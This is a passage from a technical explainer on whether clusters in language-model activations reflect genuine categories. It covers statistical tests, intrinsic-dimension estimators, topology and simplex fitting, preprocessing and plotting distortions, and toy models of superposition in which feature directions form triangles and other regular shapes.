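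To correct for this, Gao and colleagues propose selective inference, which accounts for the fact that the groups were chosen by clustering the same data. Their p-value is the probability, among datasets that would have produced these two clusters, of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal. To calculate it, they move the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their means, leave everything else unchanged, and determine at which distances the algorithm still finds the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means are 4 units apart and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances from 2.8 upwards, not with all distances from zero. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) provides a version for k-means, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters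 after K-means clustering* (2024) extends it to several clusters at once.

The method assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, which activations may not satisfy. It also tests only whether the clusters have different means, which can be true without categories. The underlying model treats each point as a true position plus noise. If the true positions fill an interval evenly and the noise is small, the left and right halves do have different means, so a significant result is correct. Selective inference protects against mistaking noise for a difference, but it can't distinguish a graded difference from a discrete one.

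Held-out data can help if the test does not depend on assigning the new points to clusters. For example, a researcher can fix the border between two clusters using half of the data, then measure how densely the other half fills the region around it. A continuous range would show no dip in density there. A researcher can also test whether the clusters predict something other than position, such as the model's output on new inputs, but clusters that divide a continuous range can pass this test too.

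### Two analyses from 2026

Some researchers have reported weak separation and adjusted their claims to it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it reasoned about moves in a simple grid world. They averaged the layer 15 residual-stream activations over each sentence of reasoning, which gave 153,622 vectors of 2,880 dimensions. For clustering, they sampled 25,000 of these, reduced them to 100 dimensions that kept 78% of the variance, and scaled each vector to length one.

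HDBSCAN labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, although the clusters it did find were locally better separated than those from k-means. Okcu and colleagues chose k-means with K = 12 for the main analysis because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. K-means also had the best Calinski–Harabasz score of the methods that do this, but when k is fixed, that score favours k-means because it rises with explained variance, which k-means maximises.

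Okcu and colleagues then compared the clusters with independent labels for what each sentence does, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means the clusters and labels are independent and 1 means each determines the other. A language model produced the labels and was unreliable on one of the types, so labelling errors may account for part of the mismatch. They declined to treat the clusters as semantic categories and referred to them by number.

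The clusters nevertheless carried information about the model's decisions. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on its final move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. Clusters that are only pieces of a continuous range could produce this result if the activations changed gradually as the model approached a decision. The high share of points that HDBSCAN labeled as noise suggests such a range, but we can't tell how much noise to expect without running HDBSCAN on comparable data that lack clusters.

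In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, Ollu and Komodakis (2026) used k-means to cluster token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each entry of a model's vocabulary before any context comes in. Each embedding had 768 numbers, and they usually used 16 clusters. The silhouette scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.075 across all their clusterings, and they write that they do not read these scores as evidence of well-separated clusters.

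Such low silhouette values are hard to interpret on their own. In 768 dimensions, two round groups about 13σ apart, with a wide gap between them, would have a silhouette of roughly 0.05. A single Gaussian cloud split with k = 2 would reach the same value if one direction held about 8% of its variance and the rest were spread thinly over the others. Measuring the density along the line between the two centroids would distinguish these cases.

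The clusters were still readable. With 16 clusters, k-means split one vocabulary into groups such as punctuation, function words and concrete nouns. Ollu and Komodakis also used the clusters to train language models that generate text by gradually removing noise from a whole passage at once. Having the models predict each token's cluster alongside the token itself improved the generated text, while randomly assigned clusters brought no improvement.

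The random control shows that it matters whether tokens in a cluster have similar embeddings. It doesn't show that the borders between clusters are in the right places, because random assignment destroys the similarity altogether. A better control would divide the same embeddings into 16 compact regions with different borders. If those regions helped the model just as much, the benefit would come from knowing roughly where a token's embedding lies, and any reasonable way of dividing the space would provide it.

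## Measuring the dimension and shape of a cloud of activations

Researchers can measure how many directions a cloud of activations extends in, how many separate pieces it has, and whether it has corners, all without dividing it into groups. Two simple clouds are useful for checking what each measurement can detect. In one, three equally large, tight clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In the other, points fill the triangle evenly. Only the first cloud has gaps, so a measurement that gives the same result for both can't show whether there are categories.

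### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. Analysts often count how many directions they need to reach a threshold such as 90% or 99% of the variance. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

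PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals D if D directions have equal variance and the others have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count, because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it.

Suppose the three clusters lie at distance R from the centre of the triangle, at (R, 0) and (−R/2, ±√3R/2). The variance along each axis is R²/2, so the participation ratio is (R²)² / (R⁴/4 + R⁴/4) = 2. The evenly filled triangle has a variance of R²/8 along each axis, so its participation ratio is also 2, as is that of a ring or a disc. Doubling the size of the filled triangle makes its covariance matrix identical to that of the three clusters. PCA uses only this matrix, so neither the participation ratio nor any other summary of the eigenvalues can distinguish the two clouds.

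The ratio is also sensitive to noise and sample size. Adding noise to each of 768 dimensions, with 1% of the variance of each main direction, raises the ratio from 2 to about 44. Small samples lower it. Chun and colleagues show that with P inputs and Q recorded units, the measured value is roughly 1 / (1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ), where γ is the true value. Recording every unit in a layer removes the 1/Q term, but with 100 inputs, a true value of 100 is still measured as about 50.

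*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that in language models, the participation ratio gave too few directions to cover more than 60–80% of the variance. The paper used a 99% variance threshold instead.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

TwoNN, a widely used estimator from 2017, looks at the immediate surroundings of each point. It takes the ratio μ of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest one. Suppose the surrounding points evenly fill a region of d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. A ball with a radius μ times smaller has μ^(−d) of the volume, so the ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). Half of all ratios are above 2 on a line and above 1.41 on a flat surface, but in 20 dimensions half are below 1.035.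 The estimate from n points is

d = n / Σ log μᵢ.

TwoNN returns 2 for the filled triangle. For the three tight clusters, a point's two nearest neighbours almost always belong to its own cluster, so the estimate depends only on how points scatter within clusters. If that scatter is noise in hundreds of dimensions, the estimate is large. TwoNN then distinguishes the two clouds by the noise within clusters, not the gaps between them. If the clusters were small flat discs, TwoNN would return 2 for them as well.

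Noise can also hide the filled triangle. With 10,000 points in a triangle of side 1, the nearest neighbour is about 0.0033 away on average. In 768 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00008 in each dimension is enough to match this spacing. With more noise than that, TwoNN mostly measures noise in both clouds. Gride, a later estimator, can measure the shape at a larger scale by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th.

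### Estimates for language models

In recent studies, these estimates are far below the width of the models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tested 28 open-weight models on tasks including multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, although each activation consisted of 768 to 4,096 numbers. In the MLP outputs, the estimate rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell, while in the residual stream it changed more smoothly. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19–22, or 1–3% of the width, in the middle layers of six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

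The peak in the middle layers also appears in larger models, but its height depends on the text. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The highest estimates came from passages of 100 words, followed by sentences of 18 words and then sentences of about 8 to 13 words.

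A single dimension estimate per layer also hides differences between inputs. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate dimension around each text excerpt, using its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference excerpts. The estimates varied widely within a layer, and in the middle layers of three models, features such as sentence length and grammatical structure predicted 44–55% of that variation. Domenichelli and colleagues used large neighbourhoods because smaller ones gave unstable results, but they caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local.

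It is less clear what the estimators measure. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, as they argue nearly all networks do. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many possible texts and each one produces a single point. The rise in the estimates in the early layers must therefore have another cause. In three language models, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread over many directions. One possible explanation is that a layer can amplify differences that were previously too small to affect the neighbour distances. The estimates would then show how many directions matter at a given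 scale. PCA results vary more across models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia showed the opposite trend to those of BERT, Gemma and Llama.

A dimension estimate of 20 could come from one continuous shape with 20 dimensions, or from thousands of separate clusters whose points each scatter in 20 directions. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found a way to distinguish these cases for individual words. They collected sets of 10,000 activations, each for a noun at the end of a passage, and varied the number of different nouns, n, from 1 to 10,000, so that each noun had m = 10,000/n activations. Gride estimates dimension by comparing an activation's distances to its (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can be the same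 noun in other contexts. Once k/2 reaches m, both must be activations of other nouns, and the estimate describes how nouns lie relative to one another. In all eight models, the estimates began to change at k = m, as this reasoning predicts.

They also counted how many of each activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours came from the same noun. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all did. This is good evidence of separate groups, because if the nouns were adjacent pieces of a continuous range, activations near a border would have neighbours from the other side. By the final layers, the share of same-noun neighbours had fallen to 0.2–0.4 in the samples with the most varied nouns. The groups in the earlier layers correspond to individual words, which are already discrete in the input. The result doesn't show whether the model also has separate groups for broader categories such as animals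 or tools.

The same mechanism can produce misleading comparisons. Nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions in natural text, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With k = 128, the estimate for nouns therefore mostly compared different words, while the estimate for prepositions mostly compared different uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

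### Counting connected pieces

Persistent homology records how a cloud is connected at different scales. The simplest version links all pairs of points closer than a distance r and counts the connected pieces as r grows. For three tight clusters, the count quickly drops to three, stays there until r is large enough to bridge the gaps, and then falls to one. For the filled triangle, it drops to one without staying at three for long. The method can also count loops, so it distinguishes a ring from a disc.

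A thin chain of stray points between two clusters is enough to join them early. HDBSCAN is less affected because it takes density into account. High-dimensional noise is harder to deal with because it makes distances within and between clusters nearly equal. In 768 dimensions, these distances differ by only about 3% even if the clusters lie 10σ apart, so the number of clusters stays at three over only a very narrow range of distance thresholds. Projecting the data onto a few principal components first helps if the clusters differ along those components.

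### Fitting a simplex

Archetypal analysis, which dates from 1994, looks for the corners of a cloud. It chooses K extreme points a₁, …, a_K, called archetypes, and describes each activation as a mixture of them:

x ≈ w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σwⱼ = 1.

The archetypes are mixtures of data points, so they can't lie outside the cloud. Each point's weights on the archetypes are barycentric coordinates. With three archetypes, (1, 0, 0) is a corner of the triangle, (½, ½, 0) is the middle of a side, and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is the centre. K-means minimises the same squared error, but it requires one weight to be 1 and the others to be 0, and its centroids can lie in the middle of groups.

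Fitting gives a triangle for both of our clouds, but the weights are distributed differently. In the three tight clusters, nearly every point has one weight close to 1. In the evenly filled triangle, only 3% of points have a weight above 0.9, because these points lie in three small corner triangles, each with one tenth the side length of the whole and 1% of its area. The distribution of the weights therefore helps show whether a cloud has gaps, which the triangular fit alone does not.

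Archetypal analysis returns K corners for any data. If the data fill a disc, an equilateral triangle with its corners on the rim leaves 59% of the disc outside. The method assigns the points there to the nearest place on a side, so many points appear to be mixtures of exactly two archetypes, even though the disc has no sides or corners.

AANet, a neural version of archetypal analysis, can also fit curved shapes. One network converts an activation into K weights, one per archetype, and another reconstructs the activation from them. Both networks are trained together with the archetypes. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted AANet for several values of K and looked for an elbow, the point after which adding archetypes barely reduces the error. This flexibility makes a good fit weaker evidence of a simplex, because the network can also bend a disc into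 a triangle. When Levinson applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B, three random groups of SAE latents passed a screen for simplex shape.

### Known shapes and discovered shapes

A researcher who already knows which shape to expect can train a linear probe, a linear function that predicts each input's coordinates in that shape from its activations. For example, if each input has known probabilities for three hidden states, the probe learns to predict these three numbers, and a plot of its predictions shows a triangle if it succeeds. The triangle comes from the labels, and if there are fewer activations than dimensions, a probe can reproduce almost any arrangement of its training points, even a random one.

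Accurate predictions on new inputs show that the activations encode the coordinates linearly, but the triangle may still be a minor part of the cloud, because a probe can find directions that hold very little variance. PCA and archetypal analysis need no labels but may miss a shape in such directions. Levinson tested the label-free approach on a small transformer whose training data came from five independent hidden processes. The approach found the right number of corners for all five, and the recovered coordinates accounted for an average of 61% of the variance in the true ones.

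Finding a shape in activations without using labels does not show where the shape came from. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which words occur together in blocks of Wikipedia text and applied PCA to the data for the names of the twelve months. The months formed a circle without any network processing the text. A similar circle in a network's activations may therefore reflect which words appear together, so it is useful to compare the activations with the raw data.

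### Distortions from preprocessing and plotting

**High-variance dimensions.** In some language models, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading Between the Layers* that these "rogue" dimensions are one possible reason for a large gap between the largest and smallest singular values of a layer's activations. If one of 768 independent coordinates has 50 times the standard deviation of the others, it accounts for 77% of the variance, and the participation ratio is only 1.7. Distances, and therefore k-means clusters, then depend mostly on that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but gives pure-noise coordinates the same weight as the others.

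**Unit length.** Subtracting the mean and scaling every activation to length one turns a filled equilateral triangle into a ring, because each point keeps only its direction from the centre. The corners are twice as far from the centre as the middles of the sides, so a narrow wedge pointing at a corner contains four times as many points as an equally narrow wedge pointing at the middle of a side. The ring is therefore crowded in three places, even though the triangle was evenly filled. Models also rescale activations themselves, and Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because a normalisation step there changes the activations drastically.

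**Averaging over prompts.** Researchers often average a word's activations over many prompts before plotting it. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the spread to a tenth. If two groups have means 1σ apart, their individual activations overlap heavily, but their averages scatter by only 0.1σ and look well separated. Looking for gaps therefore requires the individual activations, because averaging removes their spread.

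The variation that prompts add to a cloud of activations may also have structure. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in five other prompts, such as one about the feelings a word evokes. Changing the prompt moved different words in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variance in these movements. Concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones.

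Some noise remains after averaging and raises the participation ratio. To remove it, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits the contexts in half and uses only the covariance between the two sets of averages, since their noise is independent.

Researchers also use UMAP, or the similar method t-SNE, to draw activations in two dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. Few links cross a slightly sparse region, so it can appear as a clear gap in the picture. Because the layout depends on these links, the distances between groups and the apparent density within them are also unreliable.

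Mabrok plotted the final-layer activations of three models with UMAP and took the visible clusters as confirmation that tokens correspond to regions of the space. Activations for which the model clearly preferred one next token lay inside the clusters, and uncertain ones lay between them. But the model would also be less certain near the borders between tokens' regions if those regions divided up a continuous shape, so this pattern doesn't establish that the gaps between clusters are real.

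Prieto and colleagues had a better basis for comparison. They trained small networks to compress the record of which words occur in a text, then used UMAP to plot the direction each network had learned for each word. Words with related meanings formed distinct clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training also penalised large weights. These differences probably reflect changes in the networks, since UMAP didn't produce equally clear clusters every time, but the plots can't show whether there are empty gaps between the groups. For activations from a single model, using the same UMAP settings to plot a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would show how much clumping UMAP adds.

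## Toy models in which features form simplices

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to check whether a shape in its activations reflects categories. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they defined. When the features were independent, equally common and equally important, their directions often formed regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, although nothing in the data linked the features that shared a shape.

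### The network and its training

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the hidden space, so h is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To estimate feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with the same vector Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

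L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than PCA, so it represents the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

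### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Suppose that only feature i is active, with a value of 1, and that all biases are zero. The estimate for any other feature j should be zero but is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ). Adding up the errors over all inputs of this kind gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term is the cost of representing features too weakly or not at all, and the second is the cost of interference. Interference costs nothing if the dot product is negative, because the ReLU removes it. In a network without the ReLU, negative dot products cost as much as positive ones, and representing more than m features never pays.

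The ReLU can't remove all errors when several features are active at once, but such inputs are rare if the features are sparse. To work this out for three features in two dimensions, we assume that each feature is active independently with probability p and has the value 1 when active. Each feature the network represents has a direction of length one and no bias, and the network outputs the average value for any feature it drops.

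| Arrangement | Expected squared error | Error at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, the third dropped | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| One feature at right angles to an opposite pair | 2p² | 0.0050 |
| Three features at 120° to each other | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.0039 |

The triangle makes no error when only one feature is active. When two are active, each lowers the other's estimate from 1 to ½, for a total squared error of ½. When all three are active, their directions add up to zero and the network outputs zero for all three. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout could correct this error, because the hidden vector is the same as for an input with no active features. The three arrangements are equally good at p = 1/3. Below that, the triangle is best, and above it, dropping a feature is best.

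### The regular simplex

If the network represents a fixed number of equally important features with vectors of length one, it can lower its loss only by reducing the interference between them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. When two features are active at once, large negative dot products also increase the loss, as in the triangle, so the best arrangements keep the overlaps small and spread them evenly.

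Suppose n vectors of length one add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The dot product of any one of them with the sum is then also zero. It consists of 1, from the vector with itself, and n − 1 terms equal to c, so

1 + (n − 1)c = 0, and c = −1/(n − 1).

The cosine between each pair is −1 for two vectors, −1/2 for three and −1/3 for four. The vectors are the corners of a regular simplex, which is a segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron in these cases. Because they sum to zero, n of them fit into n − 1 dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared cosines for any n unit vectors in m dimensions, counting each pair twice, and the simplex reaches it.

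Another way to construct the same simplex is to take n perpendicular axes and project out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which all features increase together. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the best direction to give up when features are equally important and sparse.

They also define the dimensionality of a feature, which measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)².

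Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In a regular simplex, the denominator is 1 plus n − 1 terms of 1/(n − 1)², so

D = 1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1)) = (n − 1)/n.

Together, the n features therefore use n − 1 dimensions. Features in the toy models also formed two shapes that are not simplices, the pentagon and the square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45°.

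| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

### Orthogonal groups in larger models

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. The features split into small groups instead of forming one large shape. Each group had its own few dimensions, at right angles to those of the other groups, and the values of Dᵢ clustered around the fractions in the table. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. Some shapes that look like single solids are also made of such groups. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. The features in the triangle then have D = 2/3 and those in the pair have D = 1/2, whereas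 splitting the dimensions evenly would give each feature 3/5. Features in different groups don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one input.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) called the same quantity "capacity" and proved that the values of Dᵢ can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions. If the sum reaches this limit, the features must split into orthogonal blocks, and the vectors within each block must cover all directions evenly, but a block can be any size. In their toy model, which squares its hidden values and adds them up, all the features that shared dimensions formed one large block. The small, regular groups therefore depend on the activation function and the task as well as on the data. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was partly specific to their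 toy model.

### Weight vectors are not activations

Each corner of these simplices is the column of the weight matrix for one feature. Each input's activations can lie elsewhere. In the triangle, an input with no active features lies at the centre, and an input with one active feature lies on the line from the centre to that feature's corner, at a position that depends on the feature's value. If two features are active with value 1, their vectors add up to a point outside the triangle, directly opposite the third corner. So the three corners don't imply that the activations form three clusters, and they don't represent the average activations of three categories.

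Clustering the weight vectors wouldn't recover the groups either. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 if they are at right angles, 3 if they belong to the same triangle and 4 if they are opposite. Features in the same group are therefore farther apart than features in different groups, so k-means tends to put features from the same group in different clusters. To find the groups, we have to check which dot products are zero.

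### Unequal and correlated features

To test the effect of unequal feature frequencies, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent five features in two dimensions. Four of the features were each active 5% of the time, and the frequency of the fifth varied. As the fifth became rarer, the others moved towards it and the pentagon deformed smoothly. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched abruptly to one in which the other four features formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was not represented. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

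They also trained networks on features that tend to be active together. The networks usually represented these features in directions at right angles, which avoids interference. In a model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten such features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. When there weren't enough dimensions for this, correlated features lay side by side. If they were also active often enough, they merged into a single direction, and the network could no longer distinguish them.

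In the toy models, features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions. The values of a category, such as the days of the week, are features of this kind, so we might expect them to form a simplex. But independent features also formed pairs and triangles, so a triangle of directions is weak evidence that three features are alternatives to one another.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between features that share dimensions because they are related and features that share them only to save space. Its examples of related features are rock, paper and scissors, which form a triangle, and heads and tails, which form an opposite pair. In a toy model with independent features, the same two shapes would arise only to save space.

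### What follows when a network uses its full capacity

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and a wide range of sparsity. In nearly all of them, the Dᵢ values summed to almost exactly m, the number of hidden dimensions. They then proved what follows if the sum is exactly m.

The proof uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which describes how the feature vectors are spread over the hidden space. The denominator of the dimensionality can be written in terms of F, so that Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

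Dᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ.

The right-hand sides add up to m over all features. If the values of Dᵢ also add up to m, each of these inequalities must be an equality, which requires FWᵢ to be a multiple of Wᵢ. Each feature vector then lies in a single eigenspace of F, a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor λ. Ivanov and colleagues call this spectral localisation. Features with different λ are at right angles, and those with the same λ form a tight frame, which means they evenly cover their shared dimensions. If p features of equal length share d dimensions in this way, each has D = d/p, which gives all the fractions in the table above.

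This is essentially the block structure that Scherlis and colleagues had found, with a more direct way to detect it. The real models came close to the limit without reaching it, and in the sparsest ones a few features were spread over several eigenspaces.

The eigenspaces don't fully determine the shapes. Reversing one corner of a triangle puts the three directions at 0°, 60° and 120°. F and every value of D stay the same, but two of the three cosines become positive. The vectors of a simplex must also add up to zero, and Ivanov and colleagues include this condition in their test for simplices. For other shapes, they compare the full pattern of dot products with known symmetries, because different shapes can have the same number of features and dimensions. A cube and a square antiprism, for example, both have eight features in three dimensions.

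An eigenspace can also contain many groups. Ten separate triangles of unit vectors all have λ = 3/2, so they share one eigenspace of 20 dimensions. Thirty unit vectors can cover those 20 dimensions just as evenly without forming a single triangle, and each would still have D = 2/3. Features whose dimensionalities cluster at 2/3 may therefore form triangles, but the cluster doesn't prove that they do.

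Regular shapes may matter less in larger models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the 2022 toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Its theory treats interference as random noise and assumes no regular shapes, yet it closely predicted the loss and the number of features represented. The theory assumes the smallest possible average squared overlap, so the features use the full capacity here too. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each would have D = 1/10 and a typical cosine of about 0.03 with any other feature.

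The same experiment produced two groups that did not correspond to any groups in the data. When the hidden space was small, some features had long vectors and the others had vectors close to zero, with few in between. The biases split in the same way. The network represented one group and dropped the other, but all the features had the same statistics, so the split must have come from chance differences in initialisation and training. In wider networks, all features were represented and the two groups became one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models also show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with the predictions of its toy model. If so, the toy models with small, regular groups may not describe language models well.

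### Clusters from word co-occurrence

Features of real text depend on one another and vary in frequency, so Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on text from Wikipedia. Each input represented a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Its features were 10,000 frequent words, each with a value of 1 if the word occurred in the block and 0 if not. These are the networks whose UMAP plots showed clusters of related words at 200 hidden dimensions, weaker ones at 800, and clusters again with weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

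In the original toy model, related features didn't cluster like this unless dimensions were scarce, because overlap mostly caused errors. Overlap can help in real text, where features such as "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" correctly raises the estimate for "Christmas", which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. When "December" occurs without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU can keep the estimate for "Christmas" at zero.

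The word "Beatles" shows how much a network can rely on this. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real blocks of text, the network accounted for more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the estimate in 81% of the blocks that contained "Beatles".

The clusters depend on the network's width because a narrow network has to compress the text. It can reconstruct much of the text by keeping only the main patterns of co-occurrence, as PCA does, and words that follow the same patterns then get similar directions. A wider network can represent more words separately. Weight decay favours the PCA-like solution because it needs smaller weights. If all 10,000 words had separate vectors of about length one, the squared lengths would add up to about 10,000, whereas the total for a projection onto 200 principal components is only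 200.

Prieto and colleagues found the same change with width in a smaller experiment, using data with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 they were all at right angles. The data had the same correlations each time, so none of the three shapes can be read simply as the structure of the data.

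Clusters of words can look meaningful even when the network represents the words themselves badly. At 200 dimensions, the science words formed smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructed many of them only partially. Even words for which it explained less than 30% of the variance clustered by meaning. A word's place in a cluster can therefore reflect which words it appears with in text, without showing that the network can recognise the word itself.

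The network was trained only to reconstruct which words were present, not to sort them into categories, so co-occurrence and compression are enough to produce clusters of feature directions. Similar clusters in a language model could have the same origin. Retraining the network after shuffling each word's occurrences across the blocks would test whether co-occurrence is the cause. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes its correlations with other words, so if co-occurrence is the cause, the clusters of related words should disappear.

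Prieto and colleagues also give an example of geometry that can't come from co-occurrence. They trained a network to predict the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data in which no two cities appeared together more than once. The network's city vectors still contained a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities the probe had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. To test whether the network used this map, they removed parts of the vectors. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

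## What k-means finds in a triangle of features

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues can store three features in two dimensions by pointing their directions 120° apart. Suppose a researcher finds activations in such a plane without knowing how they arose, and runs k-means on them. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three directions, each of length one, an activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, where the x's are the strengths of the features. What k-means returns depends on how the strengths vary:

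- **A. Points:** exactly one feature is on, always at strength 1.
- **B. Rays:** exactly one feature is on, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- **C. On/off features:** each feature is independently on, at strength 1, or off.
- **D. Mixtures:** the strengths add up to one, and the activations evenly fill the triangle with corners w₁, w₂ and w₃.

We can't tell from a single activation which combination of feature strengths produced it. The three feature directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) produces the same activation as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). We can recover the strengths from the activation only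 if we know that at most two features are on.

### One feature at a time

For the three points, k-means with k = 3 places a centroid on each point and explains 100% of the variance. Each cluster corresponds to one feature, and reading the clusters as categories is correct.

For the rays, the total variance is the average squared strength, 1/3. With k = 3, each ray becomes a cluster with its centroid halfway along. The variance within the clusters is 1/12, so the clusters explain 75% of the total. A point's cluster correctly identifies the active feature but not its strength.

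With k = 4, the best solution adds a cluster around the centre. If this cluster takes the points with strengths below t, its centroid lies at 0 and the outer centroids lie at (1 + t)/2. The border must be halfway between them, so t = (1 + t)/4, which gives t = 1/3. The remaining variance is

∫₀^(1/3) s² ds + (2/3)³/12 = 1/81 + 2/81 = 1/27,

so the four clusters explain 88.9%. Splitting one ray in two instead would give only 81%. The central cluster contains a third of all activations, which come equally from all three features and have only their weakness in common.

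Scaling the activations to length one first would make the rays indistinguishable from case A.

### Combinations instead of features

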